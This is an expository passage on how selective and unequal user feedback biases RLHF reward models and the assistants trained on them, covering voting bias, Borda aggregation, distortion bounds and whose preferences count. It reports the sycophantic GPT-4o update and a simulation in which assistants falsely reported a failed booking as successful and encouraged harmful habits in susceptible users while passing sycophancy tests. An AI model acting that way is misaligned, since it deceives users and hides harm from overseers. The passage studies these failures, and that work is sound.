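The last term vanishes if people who prefer a are as likely to vote as people who prefer b. This is easier to achieve than an equal ratio for thumbs, because people praise an answer and complain about it for different motives, while everyone who votes in a comparison is doing the same thing. The two responses also share the prompt, the user and the moment, so a user's eagerness or impatience affects votes for both.

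Developers can remove another source of imbalance by randomizing which response appears on the left. Suppose that 20% of the people who prefer the left-hand response vote, but only 10% of those who prefer the right-hand one, perhaps because they have to scroll to find its button. If response a is always on the left and opinion is evenly split, a will get two thirds of the votes. If a is on the left half the time, 15% of the people who prefer each response will vote, so the recorded votes will be evenly split.

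Random placement doesn't help when the chance of voting depends on the content. People in a hurry may prefer the shorter answer and also skip the vote. If 60% of users prefer the shorter answer but only 5% of them vote, while 10% of the others do, the shorter answer gets 43% of the votes.

Differences in how strongly users feel can have the same effect. If 55% of users slightly prefer a and 45% strongly prefer b, and people with strong preferences vote three times as often, a gets 29% of the votes. When feelings are equally strong on both sides, the overrepresentation of strong opinions doesn't change the vote shares.

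A developer could not detect these errors by testing the reward model on votes held back from training. Suppose the chance of voting depends only on which answer the person prefers, and call it g(a) for people who prefer a. The recorded log-odds are then

[r(a) + log g(a)] − [r(b) + log g(b)]

This is again a Bradley–Terry model, with r + log g as the reward. It fits the recorded votes perfectly, and it will fit any further votes collected in the same way. High accuracy on those further votes shows that the reward model has learned which responses win among people who vote.

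Requiring everyone to choose would close the gap, but it would also record choices that reflect no preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes how annotators who are unsure, or who are rating a simple greeting, produce judgements just to complete the task. It recommends offering an "unsure" option and counting how often people use it. If unsure people otherwise choose at random, their votes pull every result towards 50%, which shrinks the differences between rewards but doesn't change which of two responses wins. If they use a rule of thumb, such as picking the longer answer, their votes favour answers that fit the rule.

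*compar:IA* lists similar problems among visitors who do vote. Some may not read both answers carefully, and answers that are longer, more confident or full of emojis may win even when the information is no better. Randomising the positions turns a habit of clicking on the left into harmless noise, but it doesn't correct a habit of choosing the longer text wherever it appears. These are errors in the recorded votes rather than missing data, so a complete dataset would still contain them.

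### Users who leave more records

A ranking can reverse even when a person's opinion has no effect on whether they respond, because some people respond more often than others.

Suppose 80% of a chatbot's users are light users, who prefer response A to response B 60% of the time. The other 20% are heavy users, who prefer A only 20% of the time and leave ten times as many records each. Among 1,000 users, with one record from each light user:

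| | Users | Prefer A | Records | Records favouring A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light users | 800 | 60% | 800 | 480 |
| Heavy users | 200 | 20% | 2,000 | 400 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 52% | 2,800 | 880 (31%) |

In Bradley–Terry terms, the population's preference corresponds to a reward difference of log(0.52/0.48) = 0.08 in favour of A. In the records, the difference is log(0.31/0.69), or about −0.8, so the reward model learns a clear preference for B. Because the population was nearly evenly divided, the majority for A would disappear from the data even if heavy users left only a third more records each than light users, rather than ten times as many.

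The log-odds formula also applies to this case. The 520 people who prefer A leave 880 records, or 1.7 each, and the 480 who prefer B leave 1,920, or 4 each. The log of 1.7/4 is −0.86, which is the shift from 0.08 to −0.78. A reward model that receives only the prompt and the responses can't distinguish this case from one in which supporters of B are more likely to vote. The company can distinguish them if it logs who left each record.

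Paid annotators can still contribute unequal amounts of data. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset for which a vendor hired 3,603 people in five countries and asked for their own opinions rather than judgements against a set of rules. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, but some completed many more. If the annotators who completed the most have unusual tastes, a model trained on the pooled comparisons will lean towards those tastes.

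People who have never used a chat model are at the other extreme, with almost no records. *Attention to Non-Adopters* (2025) reports that they made up less than 5% of its participants, compared with 66% of Americans at the time. In a pool like that, they would have less than a thirteenth of the influence that their share of the population warrants, and in logs of real conversations they have none.

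### Users who write their own prompts

Annotators are usually assigned their prompts, but ordinary users judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves, so the kind of prompt also carries information about the user.

Suppose half of a chatbot's users are programmers. Whatever the subject, programmers prefer terse answers 80% of the time and the other users prefer them 30% of the time. Programmers write 90% of the coding prompts and 10% of the cooking prompts. If everyone records every judgement, terse answers win 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75% of the comparisons about code and 35% of those about cooking.

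The reward model will favor terse answers for code and penalize them for recipes, with reward differences of 1.10 and −0.62, even though nobody's taste depends on the subject. If everyone judged both kinds of prompt, terse answers would win 55% of the time on each, a reward difference of 0.20. Subject and taste are *confounded*, meaning that the data mix their effects.

The model's conclusion is correct on average for the current users, since three quarters of coding comparisons favour the terse answer. But if the company starts to advertise its coding features to beginners, the model will keep rewarding terse answers, even though beginners dislike them. The few non-programmers who already ask about code get answers suited to programmers.

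Whether this counts as missing data depends on what the dataset is supposed to contain. The company has a judgement of every answer that users received, but it lacks the judgements non-programmers would have made about code if they had asked for it, much as the radio service in Marlin and colleagues' study lacked opinions of songs it never played. The company could collect those judgements by asking randomly selected users to judge answers to randomly selected prompts, although these users might care less about an answer than someone who needed it.

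### How a single reward combines people who disagree

Even when no data is missing, the reward model also has to give each response a single score, though different people would score it differently. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the resulting scores as the utility function of a "mythical" representative user, who need not resemble anybody in the data.

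Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a judgement but is not among the model's inputs, such as the annotator's identity, the instructions the annotator followed or the day of the week. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model trained on unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs ranks responses by their *Borda count*, named after a voting rule. This is the average probability that a randomly chosen person prefers a response to the alternatives.

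The result follows from the training loss. Let p(a, b) be the share of people who prefer a to b. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to r(a) to zero gives

Σ_b p(a, b) = Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b))

The left side is the average number of contests that response a wins, and the right side is the number the model predicts. Training therefore makes the two agree for every response. The right side increases with r(a), so a response with a higher average win rate must have a higher reward.

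If everyone shares the same preferences apart from random noise, the Borda ranking is also the true one. When people disagree, it can overrule a clear majority. Suppose 60% of users rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

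The majority prefers A to both of the others, yet B has the highest average win rate and gets the highest reward. The fitted model predicts that B would beat A 58% of the time, but B actually does so 40% of the time. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of Borda voting, which RLHF inherits.

The example also shows how missing data and disagreement can interact. If the dataset contains only comparisons between A and B, the model ranks A first. Adding comparisons with C, which nobody prefers to B, puts B first. Suppose users rarely vote on pairs that include C because C is dull. The missing votes are then missing at random (MAR), because the chance of a record depends only on which responses appeared. Ignoring the mechanism is normally safe under MAR, but it isn't here because a single reward can't represent everyone's preferences.

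A small change in the mix of responses can reverse how a model ranks two of them. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that direct preference optimization produces the same kind of ranking. In one of its examples, two equally large groups disagree about two responses, and a third response is middling for both groups. Raising the third response's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited data.

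They also found the effect in a Pew Research Center survey of 5,101 Americans about whether they would consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated the answers as competing responses and party leaning as the users' type, then estimated how much each group favoured each answer. The Borda ranking put "not too likely" first, although every group ranked it second or third. The average of the groups' estimated rewards, weighted by group size, put "not at all likely" first. A moderate change in how often each answer appeared as an alternative also changed the Borda winner.

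### Missing judgements and missing intensities

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate hidden context with a chatbot that advises school students on college applications. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to leave the information out.

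Two separate problems produce this outcome, and a numerical example shows how much each contributes. Suppose 40% of all students have low incomes but only 20% of the customers do. Seeing the information is worth 20 points to a low-income student and −1 point to everyone else, who find it a nuisance. Everyone votes in their own interest.

| Who votes | Want the information | Learned reward difference | Average benefit of showing it |
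|---|---|---|---|
| All customers | 20% | −1.39 | +3.2 points |
| All students | 40% | −0.41 | +7.4 points |

Collecting every student's vote removes the error due to missing people and moves the reward difference from −1.39 to −0.41. The model still gives a higher reward to leaving the information out, because most students would rather not see it. That is the right answer for a developer who wants to follow the majority, but not for one who wants to do the most good on average, because votes record which option each student prefers, not how much it matters to them.

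Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, this gap remains even with unlimited comparisons, because the comparisons don't identify which response has the highest average utility. They show that the Borda count replaces each person's utility with its percentile among the available responses, so a person's favorite response counts the same however strongly they prefer it. The Borda count and average utility give the same ranking when people's individual departures from the average vary in the same way for every response. They also point out that giving weight to intensity could let a group with extreme preferences dominate.

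People who choose with some randomness do reveal a little about intensity, because they pick their favourite more consistently when they care more. Gölz and colleagues note that many comparisons from one person would recover that person's utilities, up to a constant. Mixing single comparisons from many people loses this information. They prove that if each user supplies one comparison, every training method will in some cases fall short of the best achievable average utility by a factor of at least

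(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

where utilities run from 0 to 1 and β measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. At β = 5, someone choosing between the best and the worst possible response picks the better one 99% of the time, and the factor is about 2.5. These are worst cases, constructed to be difficult, and they assume that no comparison is missing.

Shirali and colleagues similarly find that a modest amount of extra information helps when data are anonymous. If each comparison comes with another by the same user, a developer can estimate how much people's preferences vary and partly correct for it. Anonymous data lack labels showing which judgements came from the same user, and collecting more unlabelled votes would not replace them.

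Selective recording can also offset the failure of votes to record how strongly people feel. Suppose 10% of the low-income customers vote on the Pell Grant question, because the answer matters to them, but only 2% of the others do. Out of 1,000 customers, 20 vote for the information and 16 against it, and the reward model learns to show it. A developer who then corrected for the difference in response rates would recover the customers' true opinion, 80% against, but the chatbot would do less good on average, because the correction removes the effect of how much the answer matters to each group. Response rates may not follow need, however, and might depend on free time or irritation instead.

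Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context on a real dataset collected by Anthropic. In one half, people chose the more helpful of two responses, and in the other half, the less harmful. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on both together, without recording which instruction each judgement followed. They then gave the models pairs of responses to *jailbreaks*, prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness alone scored the harmful response higher for 52% of the prompts, the model trained on harmlessness for 4%, and the combined model for 25%.

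They also trained models that predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. In one version, the features of the response explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the combined data. A low figure is a sign to developers that the people or instructions behind a dataset disagree. But the figure only reflects disagreement that was recorded. If the low-income students had never used the chatbot, the remaining students would have agreed about the Pell Grant, and the model would have predicted a narrow range of scores.

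## What happens when an assistant is trained on that reward

A reward model only scores responses. Users notice its errors once developers train an assistant to produce high-scoring responses, and this training can turn a small scoring error into a large change in the assistant's behaviour.

### From scores to behaviour

Developers choose the assistant π that maximises its expected reward minus τ times its KL divergence from the original assistant, π_ref. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one response to another gains nothing. This means that r(x, a) − τ · log[π(a | x)/π_ref(a | x)] has to be the same for every response, and so

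π(a | x) ∝ π_ref(a | x) · exp(r(x, a)/τ)

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes this as an exponential tilt of the original assistant towards higher-scoring outputs. For two responses a and b,

π(a | x)/π(b | x) = π_ref(a | x)/π_ref(b | x) · exp([r(x, a) − r(x, b)]/τ)

Any error in the difference between two scores is therefore divided by τ and then exponentiated. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that when the penalty is weak, even a small gap between two scores can move a lot of probability.

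In the earlier example of plain and warm answers, the plain answer satisfied 70% of users and the warm one 60%. Selective clicking nevertheless gave the warm answer a score 0.94 higher, when it should have been 0.44 lower. Suppose the original assistant gives each answer half the time, which satisfies 65% of users. The table shows what training does to it:

| τ | Warm answers after training on recorded scores | Users satisfied | Warm answers after training on true scores | Users satisfied |
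|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 62.8% | 39% | 66.1% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 61.3% | 29% | 67.1% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 60.1% | 10% | 69.0% |

Companies usually check a new assistant with an A/B test, in which they randomly assign users to the old or the new version and compare the results. If this company compared clicks, the new assistant would look better even though it is worse. At τ = 0.2, thumbs-up clicks per 100,000 users rise from 775 to about 1,190 and recorded approval rises from 69% to 75%, while true satisfaction falls from 65% to 60%. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, but the same kinds of users stay silent in both.

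Optimisation can also go wrong when no feedback is missing. Liu and colleagues point out that it can move the assistant towards responses that were rare or absent in the preference data, where the reward model's scores are guesses. Behaviour that earns high scores without being correspondingly good is usually called *reward hacking*. Alternatively, users may actually like the new behaviour when they see it, even if it is bad for them.

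### Love reactions at Meta

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a Llama 3 assistant, varying only the weight on a reward model that predicted Love reactions. For every version, they also used a helpfulness reward with a weight of 0.7 and a safety reward with a weight of 0.3, both based on expert annotators' judgements. They then randomly assigned users of Meta's assistant to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

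| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on Love reactions | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Love reactions compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Love reactions are rare, so a 28% increase means about 1,280 per million prompts instead of 1,000. For the moderate version, the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from less than 1% to 19%. The helpfulness scores come from a Bradley–Terry reward model, so only the differences between them are meaningful. A response that scores 0.25 lower than another would lose about 56% of comparisons with it. The researchers measured safety violations on a dedicated set of prompts, so those percentages are not rates in everyday use.

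The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. Both versions trained on Love reactions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The aggressive version overused phrases such as "bye, sending love!" and sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. In one comparison, a Love-trained version answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting.

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. That data counted silence as disapproval, so the reward model's scores reflected users' readiness to react as well as their satisfaction. If ordinary messages satisfy users more than half the time, goodbyes cannot satisfy them twice as often, so part of the doubling must come from users being more ready to react at the end of a conversation. This argument is weaker if people save hearts for answers that delight them,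 since goodbyes could delight people twice as often. Either way, the end of a pleasant chat tends to bring both a goodbye and a heart, but saying goodbye sooner does not make the chat more pleasant.

Selective recording therefore explains the goodbyes well, but they contributed little to the 28%. The aggressive version added "bye" to about 2% of responses, and if those responses got hearts at twice the average rate, total Love reactions would rise by only about 2%. Most of the increase must have come from something else, probably the change of tone. Users may have liked the cheerful answers more, or the cheerfulness may have encouraged already satisfied users to press the heart. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, which fits either explanation.

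The A/B test cannot separate the two because it counted hearts. The reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the Love rate across ten earlier versions of the assistant, but this cannot separate them either, because it shows only that the model could predict what users would record. Han and colleagues chose Love reactions partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the assistant, but they do not report retention for the three versions. Asking a random sample of users of each version whether they were satisfied would have been more informative.

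The Love model also sometimes penalised valid refusals, because users seldom reward the assistant for declining a request, even when it is right to decline. The researchers tried filtering such cases out of the training data, with little success, and relied on the separate safety reward instead. Complete feedback would probably not have helped much, because many people whose requests are refused really are dissatisfied.

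### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of sound answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began to withdraw the update three days later.

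The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy down. It says the thumbs data probably made the problem worse, because user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". The company did not report results from removing only the thumbs reward, so it is unknown how much that reward contributed.

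The small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had reacted well. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

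OpenAI's explanation is that people like agreeable answers in the moment. Selective recording could have had the same effect if users who enjoyed the flattery clicked thumbs-up while those who found it tiresome left no rating. The company's A/B tests also include side-by-side comparisons and usage patterns, which depend less on who chooses to click. If the update did well on these measures too, OpenAI's explanation is more likely to be right, but the company published no figures for any of them.

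### Ratings of potentially disempowering conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues use the term *disempowerment potential* for the risk that a conversation will distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. For example, some users had Claude write every message they sent to a romantic interest. In Anthropic's thumbs data, conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation.

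The pattern changed once harm had visibly occurred. The share of positive ratings was well below average in conversations with signs that users had acted against their values or had made value judgements that were not their own. These signs often included expressions of regret. The share was above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they did not know it was false.

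When people give ratings may therefore matter more than which people give them. Someone who sends a message written by a chatbot may regret it only the next day, after their thumbs-up has been recorded. The dataset lacks that later judgement even for people who rate every conversation.

Selective recording could still explain some of the difference. Suppose 60% of users are satisfied with both ordinary and potentially disempowering conversations. If satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate the ordinary ones, 60% of those ratings will be positive. If satisfied users are twice as likely as dissatisfied users to rate the disempowering ones, 75% of those ratings will be positive. The researchers found the same pattern across topics, so different rating habits between topics such as coding and relationships cannot be the whole explanation, though habits could still differ within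 a topic. The researchers also don't know how the same users would have rated a less disempowering answer.

They separately tested whether a reward model would encourage such answers. They used Claude to write 360 prompts likely to elicit them, sampled 32 responses to each, and checked how often the highest-scoring response was disempowering as they chose from more samples. With a standard Anthropic reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, choosing from more samples did not substantially change the rate. They did not test a reward model trained only on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the kind that the users' ratings give most reason to worry about.

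### Targeting a few susceptible users

Researchers had produced more extreme behaviour in simulations before the GPT-4o update. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models that were small for the time, mainly Llama-3-8B, on thumbs ratings from users simulated by other language models. When a booking tool failed, for example, the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, because users who heard about the error tended to give negative feedback.

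In a therapy scenario, the researchers made only some users susceptible, meaning they would approve if the chatbot encouraged a harmful habit such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage their harmful habits, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. This model scored about the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the change.

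The harmful behaviour in this result arose because susceptible users approved of it. The training data consisted of the conversations that users rated especially highly or poorly, but complete records would contain the same approval, so selective recording is not needed to explain the result. The simulation cannot show how many real people would give such feedback.

It does show a limit to the earlier example of heavy and light users, in which a reward model averaged the tastes of two groups it could not tell apart. When the prompt reveals who is asking, a model can learn a different reward for each group. A small group's preferences may then determine the answers it gets, even if the group supplies very few of the records.

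### When dissatisfied users leave

The assistant has to give the same answers to groups it cannot tell apart. In the example, 800 light users mostly preferred response A and 200 heavy users mostly preferred B. The heavy users produced 71% of the records, so the reward model favoured B. Suppose the trained assistant always gives B and 30% of the light users leave as a result. The remaining light users supply 560 records instead of 800, and the heavy users' share of the records rises to 2,000/2,560, or 78%.

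If everyone who left had preferred A, the company's data would change as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 760 |
| Heavy users' share of records | 71% | 78% |
| Records favouring A | 31% | 25% |
| Users who prefer A | 52% | 37% |
| Users who prefer B, the response they get | 48% | 63% |

Nobody is getting a better answer than before, but the assistant appears to have improved because 63% of its users now get the response they prefer. Before the light users left, the company could have found the majority for A by counting each user once, but the same count now gives a majority for B. Training has changed the missingness mechanism, since people's opinions of the new assistant determine who remains to give feedback.

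Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied this loop in services such as speech recognition, where people with minority accents suffer more errors and may give up. They model the size of each group as

λ_k(t + 1) = λ_k(t) · ν(R_k) + b_k

Here λ_k(t) is the expected number of users from group k in round t, and R_k is the group's average loss, a measure of how badly the model serves it. ν is the share of users who stay each round, which falls as the loss rises, and b_k is the number of newcomers each round. If the loss stays constant, the group settles at b_k/(1 − ν) users. With 100 newcomers per round, a group that keeps 90% of its users settles at 1,000 people, while one that keeps 70% settles at about 333.

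Retraining can make the groups' losses diverge. In one of their examples, the model picks a single number. Half the users want 1 and the other half want −1. Each user's loss is the squared distance between the model's number and the one they want, and a fraction e^(−loss) of each group stays. Picking 0 treats both groups equally, but this balance is unstable. If chance makes the split 51 to 49, the model that minimises average loss picks 0.02, the smaller group becomes slightly more likely to leave, and the imbalance grows by about a tenth each round. Eventually the model favours one group.

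*Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) notes that overall accuracy can improve during this process, much as satisfaction did in the table above, because the badly served group counts for less and less. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) gives conditions under which the difference in representation between two groups keeps growing.

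Hashimoto and colleagues also tested an autocomplete system for tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. Crowd workers typed tweets from one of the two sets, rated the system and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used these answers to simulate what would happen over many rounds. Among workers typing the African-American English tweets, median satisfaction was 3.7 out of 5 with ordinary training and 4.0 with a method that gives more weight to examples with high loss. The share willing to continue rose from 70% to 85%, which would eventually double the size of the group if new users kept arriving at a steady rate. Satisfaction and retention fell slightly for the Standard American English tweets.

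The loop may be weaker for chatbots. A chatbot can often infer from a prompt what kind of answer someone wants, so improving its answers for one group need not worsen them for another. Also, the link Han and colleagues found between dissatisfaction and departure among Meta's users was modest.

### How far RLHF can fall short

Even if nobody leaves and the people whose preferences are recorded are a random sample of users, training can serve users badly on average when they disagree. Gölz and colleagues measure this by *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the best average utility a permitted assistant could achieve to the average utility the trained assistant achieves. They put a fixed limit on the KL divergence instead of penalising it, and show that the two are equivalent.

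The lower limit on distortion given earlier for one comparison per user applies to every method. When β (the reliability of people's choices) is large, this limit grows roughly in proportion to β. Gölz and colleagues prove that *Nash learning from human feedback*, which looks for an assistant that no other permitted assistant would beat in a majority of comparisons, achieves the limit. The distortion of ordinary RLHF, however, can grow exponentially in β.

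Their proof uses three responses. The following numbers fit their construction with β = 5:

| Response | Utility for 97.5% of users | Utility for 2.5% of users | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | 0 | 0.195 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.025 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0.975 |

Suppose comparisons of a or b with c are a thousand times as common as comparisons of a with b. Response b beats c 3.1% of the time, thanks to the small group that loves it, while a beats c 3.0% of the time. The reward model therefore scores b slightly above a, even though a would win 71% of direct comparisons with b.

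Now suppose the original assistant almost never produces c and gives a and b equally often. The KL limit allows it to switch entirely to a or b but not to produce c much more often. RLHF makes it switch to b, which lowers average utility from 0.11 to 0.025. Switching to a would have raised it to 0.195.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, attributes the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses in the preference data and those the original assistant produces. It studies RLHF with rewards clipped to fixed limits. In a representative range of penalty strengths, distortion grows roughly in proportion to βB, where B is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the data and its frequency in the assistant's output. For a response 100 times as common in the data, this logarithm is about 4.6. If the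 two distributions match, distortion grows only in proportion to β, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor. The paper's plain-language summary concludes that the loss is relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

The two papers, which share an author, conflict less than their titles suggest. Gölz and colleagues had already said that their exponential bound depends on this mismatch and left open what happens without it. The reply makes RLHF look much safer for developers who collect comparisons of their current assistant's own responses.

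This dispute concerns a mismatch between two sets of responses. A mismatch between the people who leave feedback and the target population is a separate problem, which Gölz and colleagues exclude by assuming that users are drawn at random from that population. If heavy users supply 71% of the records, even a method with no distortion would maximise average utility for a population that is 71% heavy users. Selective recording can also create the mismatch between responses. If users rarely react to clarifying questions, as Nie and colleagues observed at Meta, such questions will be scarcer in the feedback than in the assistant's output.

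A good average can also hide losses for particular groups. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people to simulate one comparison from each person. Compared with serving the coffees at random, Nash learning raised average utility but lowered it for several groups. For the worst-served group, the best permitted mix of coffees would have provided 28% more utility than Nash learning did, compared with 12% more than random serving. A method that chose mixes based on people's group memberships reduced the gap to 8%.

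This method requires the developer to know which groups each user belongs to. Its guarantee also assumes that the people who supply comparisons are a random sample of the population the assistant will serve. If members of a badly served group leave between rounds of training, the guarantee for the next round will cover only the population that remains.

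## Whose preferences the data should represent, and whether unrecorded ones exist

Each bias calculated so far is the difference between a recorded figure and a true one, such as the 52% of users who prefer response A. A true figure exists only if the dataset has a definite target population and everyone in that population has a judgement to record. Analysts of medical trials have to settle both questions before they deal with missing results. The National Research Council's *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010) recommends determining whether each missing result has a meaningful underlying value, and defining what is to be estimated in terms of the full data the trial was meant to collect. A developer who trains on whatever feedback arrives skips both steps.

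### One dataset, four targets

In the earlier example, 800 light users and 200 heavy users chose between two responses. 52% of the users preferred A, but A was the choice in only 31% of the records, because each heavy user left ten times as many records as each light user. Suppose A is a short draft of an email and B a long one, and every conversation has the same one-in-ten chance of producing a record. Heavy users then leave more records only because they have 100 conversations each, while light users have 10. Another 1,000 people never use the assistant but receive the emails, and 70% of them prefer the short version. So do 80% of professional editors.

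| Target | Share preferring A | Error in the recorded 31% |
|---|---|---|
| Users weighted by use | 31% | none |
| Current users, each counted once | 52% | 21 points too low |
| Users and recipients, each counted once | 61% | 30 points too low |
| Professional editors | 80% | 49 points too low |

If the target is conversations, the missing judgements are missing completely at random (MCAR) and the log is accurate as it stands. The log is badly biased if the target is users, but the company can correct this by counting each user once. No weighting can recover the recipients' view, because they left no records. Even a complete record of users' judgements would not contain the editors' figure, so its absence is not a missing-data problem.

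Weighting by use is a natural target for a company that wants as many of its answers as possible to please the person who asked, though it may seem to let a minority dominate. If the assistant always gives B, 480 users get the draft they prefer, in 19,200 conversations. Switching to A would give 40 more users the draft they prefer, but in 10,400 fewer conversations. Someone who works with the assistant all day also has more at stake than someone who opens it once a month, and has seen far more of its answers.

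The weakness of this target is that use depends partly on how well the assistant already serves people. In the earlier example, some light users left and the remaining conversations favoured B even more strongly, so the company's use-weighted score would have risen because people who disagreed had left. The company can prevent this by fixing the weights before it changes the assistant, but people who never used the product still get a weight of zero. Weighting by use is therefore better suited to checking how well a product serves its current users than to deciding whom it should serve.

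### People who are affected but not asked

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, identified whose preferences they had used to train InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, including those of about 40 contractors, the researchers who wrote the contractors' instructions, and the customers who supplied the prompts. For most of the project, OpenAI selected those customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees. The researchers noted that a customer might want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want. They did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences.

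*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) starts from a wider target, the *stakeholder population*, which includes everyone the system will affect. Developers can rarely ask all of them, so a smaller group has to represent the rest.

People can misjudge what others prefer, even when they try to be accurate. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and Britain about using AI to decide welfare claims faster but less accurately. The public generally tolerated a modest loss of accuracy, but claimants were less willing to accept AI. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept the trade-off, even when paid for accurate guesses. An accurate poll of the whole public would therefore misstate the views of the people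 whose benefits were at stake, and asking non-claimants to imagine being claimants would not correct the error.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, tested how the choice of raters affects different groups. They collected ratings of 21 language models from 1,500 people, then repeatedly drew small groups of Americans from the data, identified each group's favourite model, and measured how well that model suited other people. Groups of 100 white people appeared to choose at least as well for the general population as representative groups of 100 did, but their choices left non-white people worse off. A developer could therefore defend the all-white sample by citing the population average, even though a non-white user could fairly call it biased. No model would have suited everyone, since even the most popular one was people's first choice only 45% of the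 time when they saw it alongside three others.

Liu and colleagues regard the choice of target as the central statistical challenge, ahead of fitting a better model. The target could be an average, a particular group, each individual, or a compromise that protects the worst off.

### Extending judgement, supplying evidence and exercising authority

Whose preferences the data should represent depends on what the developer wants the judgements for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles annotators can play.

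Under *extension*, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide, and the designers may overrule them. InstructGPT mostly followed this model. OpenAI tended to reject applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. Coyne considers complaints about an unrepresentative annotator pool misplaced under this model. Such a dataset lacks the public's opinions, but its designers were not trying to collect them.

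Under *evidence*, annotators supply information the designers lack. If the question is what a community finds offensive, unequal representation is a defect for the same reason as in an opinion poll. If the question is factual, such as whether a drug dose is correct, the designers need people who know the answer. Coyne adds that some harms are visible mainly to the people they affect, which calls for a varied pool but not a proportional one. Twenty wheelchair users might be enough to catch bad travel advice for wheelchair users, whatever their share of the pool.

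On the *authority* view, annotators act as a "mini-legislature" whose decisions the designers have reason to follow even when they disagree. Coyne argues that a lone annotator lacks this authority, but a group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative selection of the population and the developer agrees to be bound by its decisions. Unequal representation is most damaging here because the group's main claim to authority is that it is representative.

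Feedback data can accurately reflect users' opinions and still lack the authority to decide on their behalf. Suppose silent users hold exactly the same opinions as users who click. A poll that left out the silent users would still be accurate. A legislature open only to users who click would reach the same decisions as a randomly selected one, but it would lack the legitimacy that random selection gives. Statistical corrections address only the accuracy of the estimate, so they cannot supply that legitimacy.

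Coyne recommends separate training data for separate questions. Designers may reasonably settle the assistant's tone themselves, for example, but whether it should take sides in a political controversy calls for people with the authority to decide it. Thumbs ratings can't be separated this way, because a thumbs-down may be an objection to the tone, the facts or the politics. The people who click are also not a random sample, and they don't know that they might be deciding anything. A company that described their clicks as a public mandate would be making the mistake Coyne calls *misattribution*, in which responsibility appears to pass to the annotators while the designers keep control.

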